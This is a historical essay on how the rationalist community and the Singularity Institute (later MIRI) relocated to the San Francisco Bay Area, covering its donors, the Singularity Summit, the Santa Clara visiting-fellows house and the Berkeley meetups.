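# How the rationalist community moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, and the group houses it lived in

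## The people, organisations and places involved

The rationalist community is a loose network of people who gathered around LessWrong, a blog about human reasoning, and the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that studied the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Members moved to the San Francisco Bay Area from 2005 onwards, mostly after 2009. They settled first in the South Bay, around Silicon Valley, and later in Berkeley. Many lived in group houses, which are homes that unrelated adults rent or own together, sharing costs and common rooms. Several organisations grew out of the community. Part of the AI safety field, which does research and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, still has its offices in and around Berkeley.

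### The institute and its argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to its *Strategic Plan* (2011), the institute's mission was to ensure that "the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society". In older posts it is called SIAI, short for Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Since 2013 it has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

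The Singularity Institute was tiny. In February 2011 it spent about $500,000 a year and had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel, according to rough figures its staff gave in an interview with Karnofsky (2011) of GiveWell, a charity evaluator then based in New York. At the end of that year Anissimov (2011), in *A Brief Summary of Recent Happenings at the Singularity Institute*, counted seven staff, who regularly ate dinner together. The institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, was much bigger. The institute launched it with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 2006, and by 2011 it drew about 1,000 people.

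The institute reasoned that machines overtake people in one field after another, and that designing AI is one of those fields. A machine that was better than people at designing AI could improve its own design, the improved version could do the same, and the process might quickly produce something vastly more intelligent than any human. The institute called this an intelligence explosion. Whether it went well would depend on the machine's initial goals and on whether those goals stayed the same as it rewrote itself. Staff told Karnofsky that the central technical question was how to build something that keeps modifying its own source code while holding its overall goal constant. They used the term "Friendly AI" for a machine whose goals were, and stayed, good for people.

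Karnofsky agreed that unfriendly AI could threaten humanity's existence, but he doubted that the institute's work would help. He noted that the people who should have been better able to judge its arguments mostly ignored them or disagreed with them. So a reader who took up the cause in 2009 or 2011 joined a minority with little money and few credentials.

Researchers outside California also worked on catastrophic risks from AI. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, founded in 2005, included them in a broader programme, while the California institute described itself in 2011 as the only organisation dedicated to them. *The Singularity Wars*, a short history posted on LessWrong in 2013 by a long-time follower of the California group, rated Oxford's work as rivalling that group's and in some ways surpassing it.

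### The blogs

In November 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson became the main writers of a new group blog, Overcoming Bias. This date comes from the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good and that shares many members with the rationalists. *A Brief History of LessWrong* (Bloom, 2019) describes the blog's theme as how to bring one's beliefs closer to reality despite biases such as overconfidence and wishful thinking.

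In March 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong as a community blog and seeded it with his own essays from Overcoming Bias. Readers call these essays the Sequences because he grouped them into series to read in order. They draw on probability theory, decision theory and cognitive science. On the site, "rationality" means both forming accurate beliefs and choosing actions that achieve one's goals. By August 2011 the institute counted more than 100,000 unique visitors to LessWrong a month. It also listed local groups in London, New York, Paris, Los Angeles, San Francisco, Washington and over 20 other places. These groups held regular in-person meetups for readers, and only a few of them were in the Bay Area at that point.

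A commenter under *The Singularity Wars* explained why an institute worried about AI spent years on essays about clear thinking. When the institute wrote about future technology, it did not find enough people able to think about the future "in non-crazy ways". Yudkowsky therefore set out to build a community around good thinking first. Once he had gathered enough people who could see how easily a powerful machine with slightly wrong goals might produce a worthless future, the institute went back to making its case about AI. The post's author had come across the institute's website in 2005 and needed no such preparation. He or she had regarded the rationality work as a distraction from AI risk, but conceded in the comments that it had done "a much better job of bringing in good people".

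### Four people

Yudkowsky was the institute's best-known writer. In early 2011 he was also its best-paid employee, at about $80,000 a year, and was turning the Sequences into books.

Michael Vassar was the Singularity Institute's president and did much of its networking. His interests extended well beyond AI. In 2011 he wanted to assemble a panel of experts to work out what research had established on popular questions such as diet. Late that year he left the payroll to help found a medical company. He kept the title of president, as his successor explained in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, and was expected to keep spreading the institute's ideas.

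That successor was Luke Muehlhauser, who arrived as an intern in April 2011 and became executive director before the end of the year. He said the institute was "in pretty bad shape" when he arrived. In *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan*, Muehlhauser (2012) reviewed the institute's goals one by one and admitted which ones it had missed.

Anna Salamon worked with her colleague Carl Shulman on getting the institute's ideas into academic journals. By December 2011 she and Yudkowsky were also writing a curriculum for a planned rationality organisation. This became the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. Salamon founded it in 2012 with Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*.

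### Places and dates

San Francisco is at the tip of the peninsula on the western side of the bay. Berkeley and Oakland are across the water, in the East Bay. The South Bay, at the southern end of the bay, contains much of Silicon Valley, including Santa Clara and Mountain View. Berkeley is about a dozen miles from San Francisco, and BART, the regional rail system, connects the two. Santa Clara is more than 40 miles by road from either, and in 2010 BART stopped well short of it.

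The main moves were these:

- 2005: Yudkowsky moved to the Bay Area in February. The institute announced that it had "moved to Silicon Valley", to be closer to donors and possible collaborators. The announcement, which LessWrong's *The SF Bay Area* reproduces, names three staff in the region.
- 2009: Fifteen LessWrong readers spent the summer in a big house in Santa Clara under the institute's auspices, according to its *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*. A visiting fellow was a volunteer whom the institute housed and fed in exchange for work on its projects.
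- 2010 to 2011: The fellows left their Santa Clara house at the end of November 2010, bound for Berkeley. By June 2011 the institute was renting a ground-floor commercial space and a top-floor apartment on Shattuck Avenue in Berkeley.
- 2012: CFAR separated from the institute. By the summer it had its own website and charitable status.
- 2013: The institute became MIRI in January. At the end of June it and CFAR took over one floor of an office building in downtown Berkeley.

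In December 2012 the institute sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University, a separate Bay Area organisation that taught next-generation technology. It agreed to give up the word "Singularity" to end the confusion between the two organisations, and so changed its name. With the conference sold and the rationality work at CFAR, MIRI (2013) described its future as "a singular focus on research". Muehlhauser had already announced this shift to research in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), saying that the community of supporters was now large enough to supply qualified researchers if the institute could afford to hire them.

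The forty-mile move from the Santa Clara house changed who could come to an evening party. In *Bye Bye Benton* (Jasen, 2010), Jasen Murray, who ran the fellows programme, invited readers to a last party at the house. Two of the handful of replies asked for a lift, one from San Francisco and one from Berkeley. The programme took some time to find new quarters. Around the new year, a reader planning a trip to San Francisco asked on LessWrong *Where in the world is the SIAI house?* and learned that the programme was in temporary lodgings.

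Berkeley already had a group of readers by then. About 20 people came to the October 2010 meetup there, according to the notice for the *Berkeley LW Meetup Saturday November 6*. The fellows were still in Santa Clara at the time. In *Towards a Bay Area Less Wrong Community*, the organiser, Sloan, reported in March 2011 that attendance had risen from 7 to about 40 in eight months. The arrival of the institute's own people may explain some of the later growth, but it cannot account for most of the October attendance, so the institute was to some extent moving towards its readers.

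Sloan found it hard to befriend anyone in a crowd of 40 that met once a month, and he envied the New York group's closeness. He therefore announced two weekly meetups, one at a Starbucks in Berkeley and the other at Tortuga, a planned community in Mountain View. A notice for a third, the *San Francisco Meetup 4/4 7:00 PM*, followed a few weeks later. The region needed three groups because people would not cross it for an ordinary weeknight dinner. A commenter on Sloan's post was willing to attend in San Francisco if the venue was a "ridiculously easy walk" from a BART station, but was doubtful about going anywhere further.

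The institute's Berkeley addresses were close to BART stations. *Berkeley monthly meetup June 11th 7:00 PM* announced a meetup on the institute's ground floor, two blocks from a station. The 2013 office was half a block from the next station up the line and two blocks from the University of California campus, which MIRI (2013) hoped would make it easier to get to know professors and students.

By July 2012 a visitor could meet much of the network in a few days. *Berkeley visit report* (EvelynM, 2012) describes a four-day visit to the area by the organiser of a LessWrong group in Fort Collins, Colorado. She met Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky, Galef, Smith and the organiser of the Berkeley meetup, and went to a housewarming party in San Francisco. She stayed with Shannon Friedman, who shared a house in Berkeley with several other people and had been one of the two hosts of the Mountain View meetup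 sixteen months earlier.

The East Bay continued to attract rationalists after this period. In *PSA*, the former resident maia (2023) warned newcomers that San Francisco loses its rationalists to Berkeley and Oakland just as other cities do, and that a 45-minute train ride "really matters" for events and friendships. One San Francisco resident who replied disagreed, and thought the city had enough rationalists for its own community, and more ambitious people outside that community. The same resident said almost everyone interesting had left the South Bay.

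### What the evidence consists of

Most of the record comes from people who took part. LessWrong's page on the Bay Area is typical, citing mainly blog posts, Facebook threads and organisations' announcements about themselves. Such posts are dated and often give street addresses, so the order of events is fairly certain. Their attendance figures are organisers' estimates.

The institute's regular newsletters were also used to raise money. The first monthly one, which MIRI (2012) sent out in July 2012, reported two new websites and several papers under way, and promoted a fundraising drive with $150,000 in matching funds. Such documents record launches more reliably than failures, though Muehlhauser's review of the same summer is a frank exception.

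There are few surveys, and organisations with a stake in the results ran some of them. CFAR's 2017 impact report found that having moved to the Bay Area because of CFAR was among the strongest predictors of a participant's "increase in expected impact". The move may have helped people, but it may equally be that those willing to move for CFAR were already the most committed. CFAR was also judging impact by its own standards. Most journalists wrote about the community later. The New York Times articles that LessWrong's page lists date from 2023 and 2025, a decade or more after the houses in Santa Clara and Berkeley filled up.

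There is no register of who moved, no count of arrivals or departures for any year, and no list of the houses from the time. People who left wrote less than people who stayed, so the surviving accounts over-represent those for whom the move worked out or who cared enough to argue about it in public.

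## Why the Singularity Institute settled near the tech industry

### From Atlanta to Silicon Valley

Before 2005 the Singularity Institute was a very small operation based in Atlanta, Georgia. *Singularity Institute* (2011), a copy of the institute's Wikipedia article from that year, lists a couple of conference appearances in 2003 and a website about Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, launched two days before the film *I, Robot* opened in 2004. A fundraising drive that summer and autumn brought in $35,000.

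In its notice of the move early in 2005, reproduced on LessWrong, the institute said it hoped to "stay in better contact with donors" and to find staff and collaborators. The wording suggests that it already had donors in California, though the notice doesn't name any. The three staff in the region were Tyler Emerson, the executive director, Michael Anissimov, who ran advocacy, and Yudkowsky. Only Yudkowsky is listed with an arrival month, so the other two may have been living there already. If they were, the move mostly consisted of Yudkowsky joining them.

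### Peter Thiel's money

The most important donor was Peter Thiel, who co-founded the payments company PayPal and ran it until eBay bought it in 2002 for $1.5 billion. His first gift with a known date came in February 2006, a year after the move. According to Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, he promised to match donations to a fundraising drive, up to $100,000. He also joined the institute's advisory board. In May 2007 he provided half of a $400,000 matching fund.

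Thiel gave the institute $250,000 in the year before February 2011, between a third and a half of its income by the rough figures staff gave Karnofsky. A LessWrong commenter later dismissed those figures, saying that Karnofsky had interviewed an employee who knew little about the finances and that nobody senior had seen the notes. That can't be quite right, because the published notes include an email from Amy Willey, the chief operating officer. She put the institute's 2009 receipts at $631,794 and expected more in 2010, which would put Thiel's share a little under 40%. His foundation eventually gave more than $1.6 million in total, by the Live Forever Club's count. The three dated sums make up about a third of that.

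Thiel also introduced the institute to other rich people. In December 2010 he invited wealthy guests from Silicon Valley to an evening he called "Breakthrough Philanthropy", where the institute and seven other unusual non-profits presented themselves. According to Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes*, Thiel's foundation would match each guest's donations until New Year's Day, up to $1,000 per organisation. The reporter guessed that about 200 people were there. If each had given the institute the full $1,000, it would have received $400,000 including the match, close to a year's budget. There seems to be no public tally of what they gave.

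Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, became a donor by a different route. Staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for anyone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas, and had started giving when he couldn't find one. The staff were defending the institute's credibility at the time, but their story fairly illustrates an advantage of the region, where a sceptical donor could question many technically trained people in less than a week.

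### The Singularity Summit

The first Singularity Summit, a free one-day event, took place at Stanford University on 13 May 2006, fifteen months after Yudkowsky arrived. In *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded the press release to a mailing list and warned that seats were going fast. Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, which teaches students about the relationship between people and computers, hosted the summit. Thiel's San Francisco hedge fund, Clarium Capital, was one of the sponsors, and he and Emerson moderated.

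Several speakers came from further afield, including Ray Kurzweil, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Sebastian Thrun, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, also spoke, and the writer Bill McKibben took part from Maine on a life-size video display. The institute could therefore have assembled most of this line-up in another city. Being near Stanford gave it a university willing to host the event and a local sponsor who was also willing to appear on stage.

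By 2008 the Summit had stronger ties to the computer industry. The announcement *Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration* listed Intel's chief technology officer and the head of cognitive computing at IBM's Almaden laboratory as speakers, along with Thiel again. The organisers wrote that the Summit drew "a unique audience to the Bay Area" each year, which suggests that some attendees came from outside the region.

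The conference was also affordable. *SIAI* (2011), a review of the institute's tax filings by a LessWrong reader with no ties to it, puts the cost of the 2007 Summit at $101,577. By early 2011, staff described the event as slightly profitable. The 2011 Summit was in New York, and Thiel took part there too, so by then neither the audience nor the main donor depended on a Californian venue.

The conference was eventually bought by a neighbour, Singularity University, which issued its announcement from Mountain View (Singularity University, 2012). Both organisations had been among the eight groups at Thiel's fundraising evening. The Singularity Institute said that most of the proceeds went into a separate fund for a future "Friendly AI team" rather than daily operations.

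### The introduction of DeepMind's founders

The Summit's most consequential meeting happened in 2010. Demis Hassabis, a 34-year-old Londoner, was starting a company called DeepMind to build artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do everything people can do with their minds. In *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson describes Hassabis walking to the podium that August in a conference hall on the edge of San Francisco Bay and hesitating before he said "artificial general intelligence" aloud.

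Hassabis met Thiel at the conference and won his backing for DeepMind, according to LittleSis, a database of links between influential people. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, credits Yudkowsky with helping to make the connection. She also writes that Yudkowsky profoundly influenced Thiel's early AI investments and inspired one of DeepMind's founders. Tallinn also invested, but he has said his fund joined only in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. Google later bought DeepMind.

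Geography's role here is easy to overstate. Hassabis flew in from London, and his company stayed there after Thiel invested. The institute ran a conference that Thiel paid for and attended, where someone with an AI company to pitch could approach him. Whether an institute in Atlanta could have run that conference depends almost entirely on whether it could have attracted Thiel as a backer.

The institute had moved west to raise money for its own work. Oddly for an organisation worried about badly designed AI, its move also helped a company trying to build AI raise money.

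### Programmers and researchers

The 2005 notice had promised collaborators as well as donors, but there is less evidence of the collaborators. In early 2011, staff told Karnofsky that Google's AGI team had hired a friend of the community and might soon hire another, which they offered as a sign that outsiders took them seriously. Many of the readers who moved to the region also worked for its technology companies.

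The institute's December 2012 newsletter described a week of research in Berkeley that November. Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Barasz worked on a mathematical problem related to Friendly AI, and estimated that their result was worth between one and three papers. Herreshoff had a mathematics degree from Stanford and had worked with the institute on and off since 2007. Barasz worked at Google and was one of eight donors who together put up $115,000 in matching funds that winter. He is a good example of the supporter the institute hoped to meet, a programmer who gave money and could also do the mathematics. However, his job doesn't show that he lived in California, because Google had offices in many countries.

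The same newsletter announced Herreshoff and Barasz as new research associates, along with Benja Fallenstein, a student in Vienna, and Bill Hibbard, a retired scientist at the University of Wisconsin. The institute could evidently recruit people who lived elsewhere when it wanted them.

### The argument over Bay Area costs

Around 2011 and 2012, LessWrong readers argued about whether being in the Bay Area was worth the rent. Part of the argument began when the planned rationality organisation that became CFAR offered pay of about $3,000 a month. Some readers thought this was close to a volunteer's wage, while others were surprised that anyone could call $36,000 a year low. One of the surprised readers changed his mind when he heard what a flat near San Francisco cost.

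Muehlhauser defended the location, writing that everyone on the staff except Yudkowsky earned between $42,000 and $48,000 and that most of them rented single rooms. The institute had considered relocating, but he thought only San Francisco and New York were really good places for hiring people and meeting important ones, and New York was, if anything, more expensive. When someone suggested that staff could work remotely, he replied that they already held plenty of video calls and had found regular in-person contact important.

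Another reader estimated that a salary of $48,000 left roughly $3,000 a month after tax. A one-bedroom flat in or near Berkeley took $1,500 and food about $600, leaving $900, which he thought comfortable for a young person without children. Rent therefore made up most of the cost of the location. If a cheaper city had halved it, the seven staff Anissimov counted at the end of 2011 would have saved about $63,000 a year between them, though the institute could have kept that money only by cutting their pay to match. The saving would have equalled about a quarter of what Thiel gave in the year to February 2011. On these rough numbers, leaving would not have been worth the risk if it carried much more than a one in four chance of losing him as a donor.

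The critics' best argument against the location was that the institute's work had little to do with the tech industry. It wrote no commercial software and did little computer science. Apart from the Summit, it mostly produced philosophical essays and papers, and few of its staff had trained at Stanford or worked in the industry around it. Its money came from a handful of large donors, above all Thiel. One critic supposed that these donors would keep giving wherever the institute was, since Thiel could keep in touch online or fly in to visit.

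Gwern Branwen, a writer and regular contributor to LessWrong, answered that Thiel would probably never have backed an institute in Atlanta. He argued that donors to every kind of charity like to meet the people they are paying, and that companies keep crowding into expensive cities even though their staff could talk by phone. He also discussed growth, which the critic had not addressed. Even if Thiel kept giving after the institute left, it would struggle to find its next large donor, and it would be rash to assume that Thiel would never stop.

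Facebook moved its headquarters to Palo Alto in June 2004, four months after Mark Zuckerberg started it at Harvard, according to the Associated Press (2014). The critic was therefore wrong to reply with Facebook as a counterexample, on the grounds that it had stayed in Massachusetts until 2011. The critic had probably seen news of a later move. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook moving headquarters from Palo Alto to former Sun Microsystems campus* (2011) reports that the company was leaving Palo Alto for Menlo Park, the next town. The correct dates support Branwen's argument, because Thiel became Facebook's first outside investor in August 2004, two months after it arrived in California. He paid $500,000 for 10.2% of the company, according to Wikipedia's *Peter Thiel*.

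DeepMind would have been a much better example for the critic, since Thiel invested in it from an ocean away. But Hassabis still had to come to San Francisco to meet him. The two cases suggest that a founder needed to meet Thiel in person once but didn't need to live nearby afterwards. The institute might have managed a first meeting from Georgia, so "never" is too strong. In 2003, while still based there, it sent Yudkowsky to speak at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group that Thiel was also supporting by 2010. But the record fits Branwen's general view. In 2004 the institute raised $35,000 in a drive from Atlanta, and within about a year of its move, a single supporter was offering it nearly three times as much.

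His other example was the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, which moved from Florida to San Francisco in about 2007 for the same reasons the institute had given. Branwen disliked the expense and thought the foundation should stick to keeping the servers running. He later stopped donating because he considered its new projects largely a waste. Yet he conceded that multi-million-dollar gifts began to arrive within a year or two of the move. His opposition to the spending makes that concession more credible, but it is weaker evidence that the move caused the gifts. Wikipedia was already one of the most visited sites in the world, and it might have attracted large gifts in those years from anywhere. Another commenter said a drawback of the new location was that the foundation hired bright young people at charity wages, and after a few years they left for Facebook or Google.

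Branwen also pointed out that GiveWell, Karnofsky's charity evaluator, had tried working from Mumbai, where living was far cheaper, and had gone back to New York. GiveWell has since moved to San Francisco, completing the relocation in February 2013.

Branwen's caution about Thiel turned out to be wise. Thiel had known Eliezer Yudkowsky for years, but in September 2025 he told a private audience that a modern Antichrist would be someone who wanted to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", according to recordings that Gizmodo reported on. By then the field had received a good deal of money from other donors, and the case for having gone to California rests more on the institute's chance to meet those later donors than on its influence over Thiel.

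### From the South Bay to downtown Berkeley

Donors, the Summit and the technology companies were reasons to be in the region, but they don't explain the choice of Berkeley. If anything, they favoured the South Bay, where the institute already was. The visiting fellows left for Berkeley at the end of 2010, and no one at the institute appears to have published a reason, so any explanation is a guess. The readers already meeting in Berkeley may have been one reason, and the trains another. Berkeley was also closer than Santa Clara to San Francisco, where Thiel had his hedge fund in 2006. Or the staff may simply have found a building they liked.

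For several months in 2013 the institute, by then called MIRI, shared an office with CFAR on the outskirts of Berkeley that MIRI described as "much-too-small". At the end of June both organisations moved to the third floor of 2030 Addison Street, in the centre of town. MIRI credited the move mainly to its deputy director, Louie Helm.

This time MIRI gave reasons for its choice. It hoped to meet people from the university, and it pointed out that Berkeley ranked fifth in the world in mathematics and first in mathematical logic. Logic was more relevant, because whether a system can keep the same goal as it modifies itself depends partly on what a formal system can prove about its successors. Sharing the floor with CFAR let each organisation use the other's rooms for short periods, as when MIRI ran a week-long research workshop, and let them split the cost of things like printers. MIRI also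 expected its supporters and CFAR's to benefit from mixing.

In 2005, the institute gave donors as its first reason for settling near the tech industry, but its 2013 announcement did not mention them. The conference was gone and research was now the priority, so being near a mathematics department was more useful than access to investors. Staff kept irregular hours, and the institute asked visitors to get in touch first. It later seriously considered leaving the Bay Area.

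## How online readers became Bay Area residents

Most LessWrong readers lived nowhere near the Singularity Institute, and moving to be near it was expensive and a little strange. Those who did usually moved in stages. They read and commented, met someone from the institute or emailed it, visited at the institute's expense, stayed on, and found a job that let them remain. People dropped out at every stage, but by far the most did so at the beginning. LessWrong had more than 100,000 monthly visitors in August 2011, while a crowded meetup in Berkeley that March drew about 40 people.

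### Reading, and the fear of not being good enough

Mike Blume, a physics graduate student in Santa Barbara, found Yudkowsky's writing through the webcomic xkcd, which his roommate had recommended. A mention in xkcd led him to Reddit, where people were linking to essays about human reasoning on Overcoming Bias. *Travel diary, days 38-47* includes Kaj Sotala's interview with him from the spring of 2010, when both were living in the institute's house. Blume still considered himself a Christian when he began reading, and the essays made him very uncomfortable because he realised he had been avoiding a conclusion he had already reached. When LessWrong opened, he started posting questions there and became one of its higher-ranked authors.

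Many readers who wanted to do more than comment thought they weren't talented enough, and the institute was partly to blame. In a document from about 2002, Yudkowsky had described the programmers he wanted for building a Friendly AI. One reader recalled that, by its standard, even the best programmers on the planet might not qualify. In comments on the *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, several people wrote that the document had given them the impression the institute had no use for them. Yudkowsky replied that his standard applied only to the final programming team, and that the document needed updating. He also conceded that Anna Salamon and Michael Vassar could work with a much wider range of people than he could.

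Salamon, who wrote the call in December 2009, tried hard to undo this impression. She knew of more than one capable person who had never got in touch because of such doubts. "That kind of timidity destroys the world, by failing to save it," she wrote. A first email only had to explain why the applicant was interested and what they could do, with some evidence. She reasoned that an extra application took her a moment to read, whereas missing a good applicant was a serious loss. When a reader wondered in the comments whether to apply, she skimmed the reader's blog for ninety seconds and answered yes. An 18-year-old who had dropped out of high school asked which skills to learn. She recommended practising how to weigh evidence fairly, learning mathematics, physics or programming, and getting better with people. She also asked the teenager to email her.

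At least 19 people emailed in response to the post, and the institute didn't keep up. Salamon admitted she hadn't answered many of them. One applicant who had written on 10 January later asked in the comments whether the message had arrived.

An open invitation wasn't enough to get Muehlhauser to apply. In his *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, he recalled that he was living in Los Angeles and assumed he wasn't special enough even for an unpaid fellowship. Louie Helm, a volunteer at the institute, called him on Skype and persuaded him to apply. He moved in April 2011, and within nine months of that first contact he was running the organisation. His story is the most dramatic on record and probably the least typical, but it suggests that the institute was losing people who would have been useful to it, since its future director nearly didn't apply.

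Blume made personal contact through a meetup in Santa Barbara, which Salamon proposed to local readers while she and a colleague, Steve Rayhawk, were passing through. The next day she talked with Blume about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly final disaster. She argued that because billions of lives were at stake, someone with a one-in-a-thousand chance of averting the disaster was doing as much good as someone certain to save millions. Blume asked his department for a leave of absence and moved to Santa Clara for the summer.

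Her arithmetic was right, since a thousandth of nearly seven billion people is nearly seven million. But her conclusion depends entirely on the one-in-a-thousand figure, which assigns one graduate student an enormous share of the world's fate. At one in a billion, the same calculation gives about seven lives, which Blume might have saved through ordinary charitable donations. He encountered the argument and the community together, so it's hard to say which persuaded him.

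### The house on Benton Street

In the summer of 2009, fifteen readers shared a big house at 3755 Benton Street in Santa Clara. The institute had run an apparently smaller summer intern programme in 2008, and at least one of its interns came back to visit the following year. From December 2009, people could apply at any time. A first stay lasted between three weeks and three months. The institute paid for the room, the food and, where necessary, the flight, but gave no stipend. Salamon preferred people to come outside the summer, because fewer newcomers would then be competing for the experienced residents' attention.

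Salamon estimated the cost at about $1,000 per person per month, including flights. At that rate, fifteen people could have stayed for three months for $45,000, roughly 7% of what the institute received in 2009. This was a cheap way to look for staff. The institute could watch someone work for a few weeks before offering a wage. Salamon said that those who proved useful might be able to stay on with a stipend.

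The offer covered travel and rent, the cost of which would have stopped most students, but it didn't replace lost income. Salamon asked a programmer who seemed a good candidate, having published papers and organised events, whether he or she was the sort of person they were looking for. The programmer said possibly, but had a mortgage to pay and would find a month without salary difficult. A student starting a statistics doctorate at Iowa State University expected no free block of time for a year and a half. Another doctoral student wanted to bring their own AI project. Salamon discouraged this because she wanted fellows to do whatever would most reduce existential risk, and she thought a project someone was already attached to was unlikely to be the best choice.

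For people who couldn't take weeks off, the house had a guest room. Serious visitors who paid their own way could almost certainly stay there for between a day and a week. Salamon also told readers not to rule themselves out because they lived in Australia or wanted to bring a partner. Even so, the terms favoured students, recent graduates and people between jobs, because somebody with a family and a house would have had to give up far more to accept the free lodging.

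Blume found living there "surprisingly easy", apart from the occasional mess and unwashed dishes, and said he preferred it to living alone. One person could cook a pot of food for ten people. Someone in the house usually knew something about any subject. Vassar compared the place to a university, and Blume agreed, adding that one of its main purposes was to seed a community of capable people who would go on working on existential risk. The fellows largely chose their own projects, which Sotala and some others had trouble getting used to. In the spring of 2010 the house introduced a points system that gave the fellows some guidance about which projects were most valuable but still let them choose.

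Santa Clara was an awkward place to live without a car. When Blume arrived, the household had one car, a manual that only Salamon could drive. Blume got his first driving licence at 24 so that he could help. He also set up a private network that let people working elsewhere connect to the house's computers.

Readers could learn about the house from the comments before they applied. A former fellow said it had an excellent library, and someone asked for a catalogue. Blume, who called himself the house librarian, posted a list of the books and the residents' Wii games. One reader bought a copy of one of the books almost at once, and hoped that seeing what the volunteers were reading would reassure people who were hesitating.

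People who already lived in the region could visit the institute's volunteers at their house for an evening without applying for anything. *Bay Area Meetup Saturday 6/12* (2010) invited readers to come at seven o'clock and meet the usual crowd and the newly arrived fellows. Another open meetup there in September marked Yudkowsky's birthday.

### A programmer from Sweden

One of the 2009 fellows, a software developer from Sweden with less than a year's experience in the industry, described the whole path in a comment under Salamon's call.

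The programmer had followed the institute online for a long time without contacting anyone, and later regretted this more than anything else about the experience. They had the familiar worry that they were nowhere near talented enough to be useful among the institute's staff and supporters. But the summer programme fell during their holidays from work, so they could try it without resigning.

The first visit lasted five weeks. The programmer worked on the Singularity Summit's website and on The Uncertain Future, a site where visitors could enter probabilities for various events and see what followed from them. The programmer also worked on papers with Carl Shulman and another supporter, Nick Tarleton, and had a huge amount to read. The fellows also played games, took trips to San Francisco and argued about unusual forms of decision theory. By the end, the programmer still thought most of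 the others were more talented, but no longer doubted being able to contribute, and credited a knack for persistent work and training in computer science.

The programmer returned to Benton Street that winter, this time mainly to look for a software job in the Bay Area, and after about three weeks seemed to have found one. Some of the salary would go to donations, and living nearby would make it easier to take part in the institute's projects.

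The house made the job search affordable. A programmer from abroad who wants to look for work in Silicon Valley normally has to pay for a hotel or sign a lease before earning anything, but this one had somewhere to live and a group of friends from the summer. The local technology industry then offered an ordinary salary, which the institute could not. The industry had supplied few collaborators for the institute's research, but it could support people who had come for the institute and needed to pay their own rent. It is unclear from the comment how long the programmer stayed, or how they dealt with the American visa rules, which can easily stop a move like this.

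Blume had a similar plan. He had decided that a doctorate in physics wasn't the best way to reduce existential risk, and he had tried writing papers for the institute, but other people were much more productive at it. In the spring of 2010 he was an intern on a start-up run by Rolf Nelson, another supporter. The two of them worked on their laptops in the sunroom of the house, building a website that collected positive and negative reviews of popular science books. Blume was using the experience to look for a permanent programming job. He told Sotala that with a steady salary he could probably pay for the food and housing of two or three full-time interns, which by Salamon's estimate would have cost him $2,000 to $3,000 a month. If several former fellows had done the same, the programme could have grown without large donors.

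The institute encouraged this route. Salamon described an informal but increasingly useful career network for people who wanted to earn money and give some of it away, and a donor, Peter Platzer, offered them job coaching. One commenter wondered whether people would apply for fellowships just to get into the Silicon Valley job market, and thought this would be fine if they were useful while they were there. Another joked that an organisation that found you a good job and then asked for a tenth of your income sounded even more like a cult, but was "totally OK with this". A third pointed out that the most respected universities also seek donations from their graduates.

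Nobody published a count of how many fellows ended up living in California. At least three of the fifteen from 2009, or one in five, were still in the house or had returned to it by that winter: the Swedish programmer, Blume, and a volunteer who had come back to write academic papers. But this count relies on comments on a post advertising the house, and people staying there had the most reason to comment. Others went home contented. One later fellow left planning to succeed in their own field and donate part of the proceeds, and valued the visit mostly for the contacts they made.

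### After the fellows left Santa Clara

When the fellows left Benton Street, the institute had not yet settled on a permanent replacement in Berkeley. A reader who hoped to visit on a free Sunday in January 2011 could not find the new address and asked, *Where in the world is the SIAI house?* One reply jokingly accused the reader of being an unfriendly AI, and the other advised writing to Jasen Murray, who ran the programme.

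This was a loss for local readers and passing travellers. For over a year, anyone who read LessWrong could have found a street address in a meetup notice, but now a visitor had to know whom to ask.

In the summer of 2011 the institute tried a ten-week course called Rationality Boot Camp, but few people with jobs can take that much time off. Murray resigned at the end of that summer to start a business, as Muehlhauser explained in his video. By then Muehlhauser had gone from visiting fellow to researcher, and the institute had hired Helm and Shulman after long periods of volunteering. Volunteers could still become employees, but only a handful a year. Anyone else who wanted to join the community in person was more likely to begin at a meetup.

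### The Berkeley meetups and the New York model

In March 2011, Sloan said that the Berkeley meetup, which had grown from 7 people to about 40, had become too big for making friends. At a meetup of about four hours, someone who talked to everyone else in turn would have had six minutes with each person, compared with forty at the first gathering of seven. In practice, people split into groups of about four and moved between conversations as their interest rose and fell. Sloan had enjoyed the first meetup more because everyone had been in the same conversation.

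Meeting only once a month made things worse. People forgot each other in between, and when they met they felt they ought to discuss lofty subjects. Sloan thought friendship grew out of personal small talk, but there was never time for it. This mattered a good deal to anyone deciding whether to move, because few people would cross the country for a monthly debate with forty acquaintances, however pleasant.

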